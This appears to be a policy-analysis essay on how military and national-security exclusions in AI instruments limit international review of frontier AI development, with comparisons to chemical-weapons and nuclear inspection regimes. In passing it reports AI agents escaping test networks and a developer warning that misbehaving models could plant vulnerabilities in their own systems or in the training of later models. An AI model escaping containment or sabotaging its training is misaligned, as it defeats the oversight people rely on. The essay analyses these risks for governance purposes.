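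The parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in the week ending 21 November 2026. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The text then weakened in stages:

1. By Thursday evening, delegations had put the operative words in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Some proposed "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate".
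2. On Friday afternoon the draft was about a "framework protocol", a term that nobody in the room could really explain.
3. During the night this became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about two in the morning the draft still contained "negotiate", along with "prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three both had gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

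Løvold favours a treaty and blames both countries in his headline. However, his account of the last night is mostly about Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu nevertheless called the outcome a "significant achievement". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that she considers a binding instrument still possible, because a group of government experts now has two years to draft a text and recommend its legal form. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity, and noted that in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

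Both assessments are compatible with the text. The experts have a firmer task than before, but any party can still stop them from producing anything binding. Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how states are implementing the existing convention. That is a poor sign for peer questioning in this forum, since the review would have covered weapons already in the treaty.

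The convention's full title refers to restrictions on the "use" of certain weapons, but the Red Cross wants the new instrument to restrict development as well. There is some support for this in the 11 guiding principles that the parties endorsed in 2019, which call for risk assessment during design, development and testing. However, another of the principles is that the talks should not hamper progress in peaceful uses of autonomous technology. This limits the forum's reach over civilian technology, and the developer of a general-purpose model would probably invoke it.

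### A forum for companies and a channel between two governments

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a research body in Geneva, set up a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in June 2026 and scheduled the launch of a forum within the centre for 22 October. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that all five major nuclear powers contributed money to the centre. Their shared funding is unusual given how far apart they were in the autonomous weapons talks a month later, though a research centre commits them to much less.

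The forum cannot bind states. WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026) lists the forum's three subjects as voluntary guidelines for companies, a shared vocabulary for terms such as "autonomy" and "safety", and the risk that armed groups misuse AI. The guidelines matter most for development. Arab 48 reports that UNIDIR counts a company's design work, choice of training data, testing and technical support among the decisions that affect a military system's reliability and the harm it might do. UNIDIR is writing the guidelines with the UN human rights office. Contributors include Microsoft, one of the eight companies on the Pentagon's list for classified networks, and some organisations that asked to stay anonymous.

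The guidelines are for systems intended for military use, so Claude Gov would plausibly qualify. For o3, they might apply to its deployment on Venado but hardly to its training.

The other new arrangement is between the United States and China. After President Trump met President Xi in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific on 10 November, when he said he expected the governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and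 competition* (2026). This exchange would concern development, but it would cover methods, and neither government has offered the other a model or a test result.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed the military use of AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He did not define "major", and the word seems to leave room for autonomy in smaller actions. China's state news agency quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. (SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump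 administration's term for AI.) In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published it.

The US–China dialogue is unusual because it is not limited to either civilian or military AI. If an unreleased model escaped from a test on a defence contractor's network, either government could use the channel to warn the other without first settling whether the accident was civilian or military. The published terms do not require either government to give such a warning.

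### Which forum would discuss training a model for defence

Suppose a defence ministry pays a company to train a new general-purpose model on civilian internet text and classified material, and both sides expect to sell a commercial version later. The table shows which forums could take up the training run, rather than the model's later use.

| Forum or text | Would the training come up? |
|---|---|
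| Summit declarations | Nothing in the Bletchley text prevents it, but no summit has produced a commitment on it |
| Seoul company commitments | Yes, if the company signed; the main government audience is its own |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Only the civilian side, and only from published research |
| REAIM summits | Possibly, as a general question |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | Yes, as a duty of care for the ministry |
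| Resolution 79/239 and the Geneva exchanges | Yes, if a government raises it |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Only if the model will run a weapon that attacks on its own |
| UNIDIR's company guidelines | Probably, at least for the version intended for the military |
| US–China dialogue | Possibly, under testing before release |

Several forums could therefore discuss it, so the claim that the two tracks together cover every subject is roughly right in this case. The Geneva exchanges have the widest mandate and membership, but UNIDIR works with the companies. A government that wanted to ask how developers should choose training data for a defence model would naturally turn to UNIDIR's work on company guidelines.

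The claim is much weaker for organisations that are neither armed forces nor ordinary civilian bodies. Los Alamos, where Venado is installed, is the obvious example. It belongs to the Department of Energy, so the Political Declaration's provisions for "military organizations" don't clearly apply to it, and a nuclear weapons laboratory is unlikely to volunteer for a discussion of the non-military domain. A domestic intelligence service is in much the same position. The Council of Europe convention would normally be the relevant instrument for such a service, but a party may exclude national security activities from it.

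The United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, both stayed out of the latest REAIM text, and China is also outside the Political Declaration. A European defence ministry that endorsed every text would have promised to train and test its models carefully, while the governments whose companies lead the field have promised less or nothing. Both countries take part in the autonomous weapons talks, but each has a veto there.

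Neither the military forums nor the civilian ones give outsiders the right to see a model, a training record or a test result, so the military exclusion at the UN removes little review that would otherwise exist. It does prevent the Scientific Panel from providing expert assessments of military AI, and governments from questioning each other about it at the Dialogue in front of nearly 170 states.

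UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, has accepted that a worldwide convention on military AI is unrealistic for now. In a Beijing lecture reported by Yang (2026) in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, he suggested that the United States and China discuss a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Such a limit could apply to a model whatever its purpose, without anyone having to decide whether a training run was civilian or military. Someone would still have to determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, including on networks where no foreign inspector has ever tested one.

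## How much of frontier AI development could escape review

No government publishes how much frontier AI work happens on networks that foreign inspectors have never entered, so outsiders have to estimate it from what they can count. They could use the money armed forces pay, the models they use, the computing power behind the work, or the stage at which the work happens. The share beyond review appears to be less than 1% when measured by money, but it can be nearly everything when measured by model.

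### Money

The Pentagon's known contracts with frontier developers are small compared with what the developers earn. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reports that under the July 2025 awards, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI would compete for task orders (individual jobs under the contract), so $200 million is the most each could receive. Biddle says OpenAI's contract lasts two years.

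The arithmetic is easiest for Anthropic of the four, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, gives revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025 and about $35 billion for the twelve months to September 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. The table assumes that the Pentagon would have spent the full $200 million, either in one year or evenly over two.

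| Anthropic's revenue | Amount | All $200 million in one year | Spread over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| Twelve months to September 2026 | about $35 billion | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $67.8 billion | 0.3% | 0.15% |

The share shrinks because the ceiling is fixed while revenue grew about fifteenfold. The last row is hypothetical for Anthropic because the Pentagon has stopped using Claude. The company told investors that government contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

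The share is harder to calculate for the other three companies. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $10 billion when it won its contract. The full contract ceiling, if paid in a single year, would have been 2% of that, and OpenAI's revenue has grown since. Google's figure is below 0.1%, but the comparison is nearly meaningless because most of Google's revenue comes from advertising. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which also launches satellites for the Pentagon.

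The contracts look even smaller next to developers' costs. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate, the four contracts' combined ceiling of $800 million would cover about eight days of payments.

The contract ceilings exclude some military spending on AI models, because armed forces also get models through other companies' software. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of Palantir's contract for Maven, a system that US forces use to analyse intelligence and find targets, to about $1.3 billion. Most of that pays for Palantir's software, and the share that reaches model developers is unknown.

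Anthropic also claims that its exclusion from military contracts cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Al Jazeera and Reuters. That could be consistent with the figure of less than 1%, because the supply chain designation also stops other defence contractors, which are private customers, from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Still, both numbers deserve some caution, since a large loss helps in a lawsuit and a small dependence on government reassures investors.

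Spending is a poor measure of what escapes review, because the price of a copy of a model has little to do with the cost of training it. A ministry that pays $50 million for a model that cost billions to train still gets the whole model.

### Models

All four of the July 2025 contractors sell their main models to the public, and military users get much the same models, sometimes with extra training. Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters in September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved off Claude months earlier. He said Maven's users now had newer versions of ChatGPT, which they liked better, and xAI's Grok, which they found faster. Adevărul repeats an Al Jazeera report that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

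Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in 2024, and the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026. Counting the Chinese cases described below, nearly every developer near the frontier has at least one military user.

The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both keep the civilian uses of a dual-use product in scope, so a military copy does not exempt a model from review altogether. If it did, almost no frontier model would be subject to review. If only models with no civilian version were exempt, the known cases would be a handful of government models such as Claude Gov, and even these appear to share most of their training with commercial models.

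Nearly every frontier model may have a copy that no foreign reviewer can see, but hardly any model seems to be hidden altogether. The more the hidden copy differs from the public one, the more a reviewer misses.

### Computing power

Developers do not report how much of their computing power goes to government work. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express, which implies a total of nearly $19 billion. If government customers used computing power roughly in proportion to what they paid, their share would be under 1%. It may be smaller, at least on unclassified networks. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil users had no programming interface and could not build agents, which use far more computing power than chats.

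Venado, one of the government's own machines, has 2,560 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. Running at a third of their peak speed, a reasonable assumption for training, they would take about four and a half months to perform 10^25 operations, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Several recent models probably took more than ten times as many operations, which would take Venado nearly four years or longer. A machine of that size can run and adapt a frontier model but is much too small to train one from scratch.

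American plans are larger. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. On the same assumption, Solstice could perform 10^26 operations in roughly two weeks. Argonne does mostly open science, but the department also announced Mission, a machine for classified work at Los Alamos. A month later Amazon promised to invest up to $50 billion in nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity for US government customers, part of it for secret and top secret work.

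That sum is less than 6% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic alone has committed to spend, nearly all of it on computing. The government's share of frontier computing looks likely to rise, but most such computing will remain commercial for some years unless something changes abruptly.

### Stage of work

Most of the risky work happens before a model is released, and the research exclusions in the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention cover much of it. The security exclusions matter mainly later, when someone adapts the model for an agency and runs it on a closed network.

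Internal use is becoming a larger part of frontier AI development. According to Financial Express, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's prospectus as warning that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". The company added that misbehaving models could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or into the training of later models. thezvi reads the filing as a plan for "closing the loop", in which AI does the work of improving AI. If that plan succeeds, more of the important development would happen at the stage where outsiders have the weakest right to review it, even without military or intelligence involvement.

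### Six cases

The table below shows whether each of three instruments would cover the work in six cases. It assumes that the Council of Europe convention is in force and that the developer's state has joined it, which is not yet true of any state. For the classified cases, it also assumes a military customer.

| Case | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention | UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue |
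|---|---|---|---|
| Model on public sale | Inside: the model is on the EU market | Inside: but the state chooses how to deal with private companies | Inside: a civilian subject |
| Same weights on a classified network | Outside: the use is purely military, though the model on sale stays inside | Outside: a defence matter | Outside: military domain |
| Classified adaptation | Disputed: the exclusion names systems and not models | Outside: fine-tuning counts as a covered activity, but this fine-tuning serves defence | Outside: military domain |
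| Model trained in a government facility | Outside: unless somebody supplies it commercially | Disputed: depends on whether the facility's work is science, security or defence | Disputed: depends on whether the work is military |
| Model used only inside its developer | Disputed: research exclusion against the duty to assess development risks | Disputed: "available for use" has no definition | Inside: but there is little published research to summarise |
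| Commercial developer under government direction | Disputed: depends on which government and on what is still for sale | Disputed: direction triggers the strictest duties and the best excuse for avoiding them | Disputed: depends on whether the direction is military |

Eight of the eighteen answers are disputed. Two of those, in the row on internal use, are disputed for reasons unrelated to security. If the table covered an intelligence agency instead of an army, two more answers would be unclear, because the UN mandate mentions only the military.

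American policy has made the fourth case harder to classify. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, ordering the Department of Energy to build the American Science and Security Platform for AI research from the national laboratories' data and supercomputers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that agreed to work with the department on the project. A model trained on the platform could serve both battery research and weapons research.

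The argument about internal use depends on Recital 97 of the AI Act, under which the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only sorts the company's invoices would clearly qualify, but one that writes nearly all the code behind a product sold in Europe probably would not, and Anthropic's own prospectus would be good evidence for the Commission. The company could reply that Article 2(8) excludes research and development in any case, which is a strong argument for an experiment but a weaker one for a model that the whole staff has used every day for months.

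### A developer under government direction

Governments can direct a developer without owning it. In June 2026, after the Commerce Department restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to ensure it complied, according to Mint. In February, the Pentagon had reportedly threatened the company with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry.

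Government ownership is a more remote possibility. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that the US government may take private property if it pays "just compensation", and that two special shares will control Anthropic. One carries 50.1% of the votes, and the other lets a trust appoint most of the directors. Neither gives its holder any of the profits. A government that took only those two shares might therefore owe far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which the company hoped to sell its stock. Porcaro concedes that a court might be sceptical, a president might need Congress's approval, engineers might leave, and a seizure is unlikely soon.

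If the US government took over an AI company, the company would keep its legal duties under the AI Act for any model still on sale in Europe, because the competence clause protects only EU member states. In practice, though, the Commission would be sending its requests to a company run by a foreign government. If France took control of Mistral, French officials could try to invoke the competence clause.

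If a government directed a company's AI work, the Council of Europe convention would hold the company to its stricter rules for public authorities, but the government could also more easily exclude the work on security grounds.

US export controls may keep a model out of EU review more effectively than any exclusion, because if the US government does not allow it to be exported, it never reaches the EU market.

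### Narrow, middle and wide readings of national security

Several of the disputed answers depend on what "national security" means, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports at least three readings.

On a narrow reading, the term covers what armed forces and intelligence services do themselves to protect the state. It would include the use of Maven by intelligence analysts and targeting staff, and the Maduro operation if the report is right, but not most office work on GenAI.mil. This reading would exempt the classified copies of a model, and whatever their users do with them, from review. It would not exempt the model's training, testing or sale. Measured by money, less than 1% of frontier AI development would escape review, and measured by model, only copies would.

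A middle reading also covers the work that companies and laboratories do for those services. Evidence of this work is stronger than it was a year ago. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records obtained through a lawsuit. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and the prototypes became the basis of the AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and war, told Biddle that the contracts have engineers "working in lockstep" with the department.

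Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists OpenAI's cyber defence partnerships beyond the Pentagon, with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

A middle reading would therefore exempt from review government versions such as Claude Gov while they are still in training, the developers' work on prototypes, and government tests of whether a model can break into networks or help build weapons. This is still a small share of the money and computing power used in frontier AI development. But it includes some of the work that a foreign reviewer would most want to see, because engineers adapting a model for a military customer learn what it does when it refuses less.

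The wide reading treats the developer as a security asset. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, directs defence and intelligence officials to help companies protect their models from theft. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that this includes defences against distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Agencies must also help to secure the data centres. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that Iranian drones had cut the power to Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates earlier that year.

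If protecting the models is a matter of national security, a government could argue that a document about how a company trains or guards them is too. That could exempt the training run, the security arrangements, internal deployment and the results of most tests from review, which together cover nearly every stage of frontier AI development. Reviewers could then examine little except the product that customers can buy.

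The word "exclusively" in the AI Act makes the wide reading almost impossible, because a commercial training run never serves only security purposes. The Act partly allows the middle reading, because its exclusion covers contractors as well as ministries. The convention's looser wording easily allows the middle reading and might allow the wide one. The UN bodies' mandate excludes only the military domain, so none of the three readings directly changes it.

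The American government has used security as a reason to help developers and to restrict their exports. There is no sign that it has told a company to refuse a European request on security grounds, so it would be wrong to conclude that it has adopted the wide reading as a legal position.

### China's joined-up development and its generative AI rules

China's stated policy comes closer to the wide reading. Under military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015, the state tries to move technology, people and money freely between civilian industry and the armed forces. In 2017 he set up a central commission for it with himself as chairman, and that year's national AI plan called for military-civil fusion in AI. Officials now use the term less often, but they still call for an "integrated" national strategic system, which has much the same aim.

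In February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's models. That June, a senior American official accused DeepSeek of also helping Chinese intelligence, though an accusation from a rival government is not proof. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed nearly 3,000 Chinese military contract notices for AI from 2023 and 2024 and found many universities and young private firms among the winners, although most of the top winners were state-owned defence groups and research institutes.

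China's military-civil fusion may be less complete than its name suggests. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so any country's armed forces, including China's, could use them without such a policy.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. An army's model, a laboratory's experiment and a company's internal tool therefore all fall outside the measures, and nobody has to claim that any of them concerns national security.

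The measures require a security assessment and registration for services offered to the public that can shape opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads enforcement, so the review is domestic, and widening the measures' scope would not give foreign reviewers any role.

Foreign reviewers can still examine a good deal, because Chinese developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe come under the AI Act and some publish their weights. The published weights make some Chinese frontier models easier to inspect, in a limited sense, than the best American models, which stay on their developers' servers.

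### What the security exclusions remove on their own

Much of the work in the six cases would escape review even if the security exclusions were deleted and nothing else changed.

- Without Article 2(3), the AI Act would cover a European army's AI systems. National authorities would supervise most of them, and that isn't international review. The AI Office would gain the cases where one company built both the model and the system. Venado's copy of o3 would stay out, because it is in New Mexico and nobody in Europe receives its output.
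- Without its exclusions for national security and defence, the Council of Europe convention would oblige parties to report on their armies and intelligence services. Other governments could ask questions, but nobody could inspect anything. Only the EU has ratified, and it has no authority over those services.
- Without the words "non-military domain", the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue could take up military AI, but neither could demand a document.

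American guidance creates no foreign reviewer, so deleting its exclusion would add no international review at all.

Deleting the AI Act's research exclusion would do much more. The AI Office could then use its existing power to demand access to examine the training, testing and internal use of any model whose developer planned to sell it in Europe. The dispute over the escaped agents at OpenAI and Anthropic would largely disappear.

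Much AI development also falls outside these instruments because the developer's country has not joined them. The United States has not ratified the Council of Europe convention, so the convention's security exclusion currently makes no difference to American developers. The AI Act applies to American and Chinese companies through their sales in Europe, so a company that stayed out of the European market would have very few obligations under it.

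Frontier AI development can also escape review where review is voluntary, because the developer or the government can stop it, as with the British institute's access to American models. The summit texts contain hardly any military exclusions, so deleting them all would add less review than making the Seoul company commitments binding and opening them to governments other than the company's own.

On present evidence, the security exclusions account for a small part of the gap in review. They account for nearly all of it when a European ministry buys an adapted model from a European developer. In that case the developer is within the AI Office's reach, the work happens inside the EU and there is a commercial sale, so little besides Article 2(3) and the competence clause prevents review. The exclusions could account for more of the gap if European armies follow the Pentagon's example or if governments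 adopt the wide reading.

### Figures that are not public

Several of the numbers that would improve these estimates are not public. The Pentagon has not disclosed how much it has spent under the $200 million ceilings, and it blacked out large parts of the records it gave Biddle. By September 2026 he had received only OpenAI's contract for classified networks and was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent contracts.

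Even that document may not be the final version. A government lawyer confirmed to Biddle that the version with the clause on "minimal refusal rates" was final, then told him a few hours later to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI says it was a draft and that the company had rejected the wording. Outsiders cannot tell from the paperwork which behaviors the military asked to have reduced, let alone how much the model changed.

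Nobody outside the companies knows how their computing power divides between commercial and government work, or between training and serving customers. Payments are a rough substitute for this information, and they miss models that reach the military through Palantir or Amazon. It is also unclear how long companies use models internally before releasing them, and how many they never release. The share of a company's code written by AI gives some indication of how much it relies on such models, but not which ones.

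It is also unknown whether any country has trained a frontier-scale model from the start in a classified facility. This seems unlikely so far for the United States, because its known classified machines are too small and a purchase of 100,000 chips is hard to hide. That inference will weaken as Amazon's capacity for secret work comes online, since a training run inside a large commercial cloud would leave no separate building to notice. There is even less evidence about China, where contract notices show who won and sometimes what they promised to deliver, but probably omit the most sensitive purchases.

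## Whether a security exclusion has to prevent review

Foreign inspectors already work at some very sensitive sites. They watched the US Army destroy its nerve and mustard agents at its depots, a job it finished in 2023, and they check the uranium at civilian enrichment plants. Sensitivity alone therefore does not justify excluding everything military from an AI instrument. Governments usually give four reasons for such exclusions: defence is a national matter, other law already governs armed forces, review would expose secrets, and rivals would not open their own programmes in return. Arms control provides evidence on the last two, because it puts the military itself under review.

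### National competence and existing law

A government has to answer to its own people if the country is attacked, unlike a foreign official who delays a warning system over a missing document. The EU's member states also say that they never gave the Union power over national security. These are good reasons for a state to keep the final decision on how it defends itself, but it can do so and still allow outside inspection. The 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds their armed forces, have agreed to such inspection.

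A defence ministry could reply that those states agreed to a treaty about weapons, which their officials negotiated with inspection in mind, whereas the AI Act is a law about products. This is a fair reply, and it justifies keeping military inspection out of the AI Act and probably out of a human rights convention too. But it doesn't explain why no other instrument provides for inspection of military AI. Even the texts on military AI don't give outside reviewers any access.

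The argument that other law already applies is most convincing for the use of force. The laws of war apply no matter what software chose the target. Most states have also agreed, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. More rules could confuse the existing ones, as India's ambassador warned in Geneva.

But governments have already found a law of war without inspection insufficient once. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but provided no inspectors, and Iraq, a party to it, used them against Iran in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, added inspection. The comparison is imperfect because no such ban exists for language models. Still, the laws of war do little to address harm outside combat. Suppose an army's copy of a model escaped from a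 test network in peacetime, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The state would have done any legal check itself, with no duty to publish it, so nobody else would have known of the risk.

### Secrets and challenge inspections

Secrecy is a stronger reason to exclude AI from review than to exclude much military hardware. If an agency trains a model on classified papers, a tester may be able to extract parts of them with the right prompts. The requests the agency trained the model to accept also indicate what agency staff work on. Inspectors' home governments may want this information.

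Supporters of review answer with managed access, in which the host covers up whatever the inspectors don't need to see. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for managed access and also applies to the military. The text published by NACWC, India's authority for the convention, lists "Military purposes not connected with the use of chemical weapons" among the purposes it permits. An army may therefore keep a toxic chemical for such a purpose, and inspectors may check what it is for. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a military purpose ends the Commission's authority over the system.

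Routine inspections cover the sites that states have declared. If one party suspects another of hiding something elsewhere, it can request a challenge inspection. The convention's Executive Council, on which 41 parties sit, can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The rest of the procedure, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, has deadlines in hours:

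1. The requesting state names the site and explains which breach it suspects.
2. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors enter the country. No citizen of either state may be on the team.
3. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site.
4. The inspectors reach the perimeter within 36 hours and may take air and soil samples there.
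5. The host lets them inside no later than 108 hours after they arrived.

Once the inspectors are inside, they and the host negotiate access to each place. The host may remove papers, shroud equipment, log off computers, or limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. It may take the measures "necessary to protect national security", though not to hide a breach. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors may not seek unrelated information or keep any they collect. National security therefore affects how an inspection is carried out, but the treaty does not allow the host to refuse one on that ground.

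American law is less open to inspection. The 1998 statute that implements the convention lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The provision does not mention any review of that determination. The convention contains no right to refuse an inspection on this ground, so a president who used the power would probably breach the convention. Another government could then refuse an American request on the same ground.

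There had been no occasion to use this power by July 2025. That month, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, reported in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no party had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention without asking for a challenge inspection. In April 2018 a gas attack killed about 43 people in Douma, Syria, and the United States, Britain and France launched air strikes a week later. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argued that a challenge inspection would have been a better response than the strikes. Governments are understandably reluctant to request one, because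 they have to disclose what they suspect, may find nothing, and might face a challenge in return.

States have asked the OPCW for other kinds of mission instead, in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Several of these states wanted the inspectors to come. The Syrian government that had used chemical weapons fell in December 2024, and OPCW (2026) describes its teams working with Syrian counterparts since then. The teams visited eight undeclared locations in November 2025 and January 2026 and took 15 samples at three of them, including one where an earlier sample had tested positive for a chemical warfare agent.

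The evidence that inspections can be compatible with military secrecy is good but incomplete. Inspectors worked for years at declared army stockpiles, and governments with many secrets accepted managed access on paper. But no unwilling host has ever undergone a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well inspections limited by shrouds and doorway visits would work against a state determined to hide something.

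### Rivals and the American offer

The concern about rivals is that an open country would reveal its secrets by complying honestly, while a closed one could show inspectors a harmless site and train its models elsewhere. The open country would then be worse off than with no review. A state can protect itself by consenting to review on the condition that its rival does too, but this helps only if cheating is detected.

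Arms control offers evidence for both sides. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles through covers that hid their design. The visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons under international inspection in 2017. A year later, Britain accused it of using an undeclared nerve agent in Salisbury, which Russia denies. If the accusation is right, the inspectors verified the destruction of the declared stock but missed the undeclared agent.

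Nuclear safeguards show that a state can gain by accepting inspection first. Under these safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on their peaceful nuclear work, but exempts the five recognised nuclear powers. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American facilities anyway, apart from those excluded for national security. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), an official US analysis, this offer was critical in getting countries such as Germany and Japan to accept the treaty, because it showed them that inspection would not put their industries at a disadvantage.

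The United States repeated the bargain in the 1990s. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the IAEA drew up a Model Additional Protocol with wider reporting and access. The United States accepted it with a security exclusion, and 61 states had signed protocols of their own by March 2002. Powell had reason to stress the American example because he was asking for ratification, and the discovery in Iraq had probably already persuaded many governments.

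The American protocol took effect in January 2009. It applies except where it would give inspectors access to work of "direct national security significance" to the country, or to places and records connected with that work, as quoted on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. The clause has no words like "it considers", yet the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* analysis claims "sole discretion" for the United States. The affected department decides whether the exclusion applies, so it is self-judging in practice.

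Inspectors still see a good deal of the civilian industry:

- American companies and agencies declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, uranium mining, and relevant imports and exports.
- The IAEA can visit to check a declaration or resolve a question, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if its inspectors are already at the site and want to see another part of it.
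- Where civilian and secret work share a site, the United States may choose managed access over exclusion, with much the same measures as for chemical weapons.

The United States declares to the IAEA only unclassified activities that it can open enough for inspectors to verify. It also refuses to let inspectors take environmental samples at current or former weapons sites. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities*, nothing in the implementing law permits anyone to give the IAEA classified information. IAEA visits in Japan are meant to establish that there is no hidden programme, but visits in the United States can't do this because the IAEA knows the country keeps undeclared nuclear material.

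At many civilian plants, the IAEA's choices limited review more than the exclusion did. According to a 2012 NRC page, more than 265 licensed facilities were eligible for inspection under the older safeguards agreement, and the IAEA had selected four.

The American offer was about equal burdens on commercial companies, so it is weak evidence of whether a rival would open a military programme. It does suggest that a security exclusion can help a state accept review of everything else. Developers that fear a disadvantage against foreign competitors have a similar interest in seeing those competitors inspected.

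### Submarine fuel and paragraph 14

The IAEA's standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons contains an exclusion for military use. These states may not build nuclear explosives, but a submarine reactor is military without being an explosive. As VCDNP (2023), a Vienna research centre on disarmament, explains, neither the NPT nor the standard agreement prohibits such uses. The committee that negotiated the agreement therefore wrote a procedure for them, which became paragraph 14. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, hosts a copy of the text, under which:

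- The state informs the IAEA of the activity. It makes clear that the material is not under a promise of purely peaceful use and will not go into weapons in the meantime.
- The two sides make an arrangement that suspends safeguards only while the material is in that activity and, as far as possible, identifies the period or circumstances.
- The IAEA stays informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards.
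- Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

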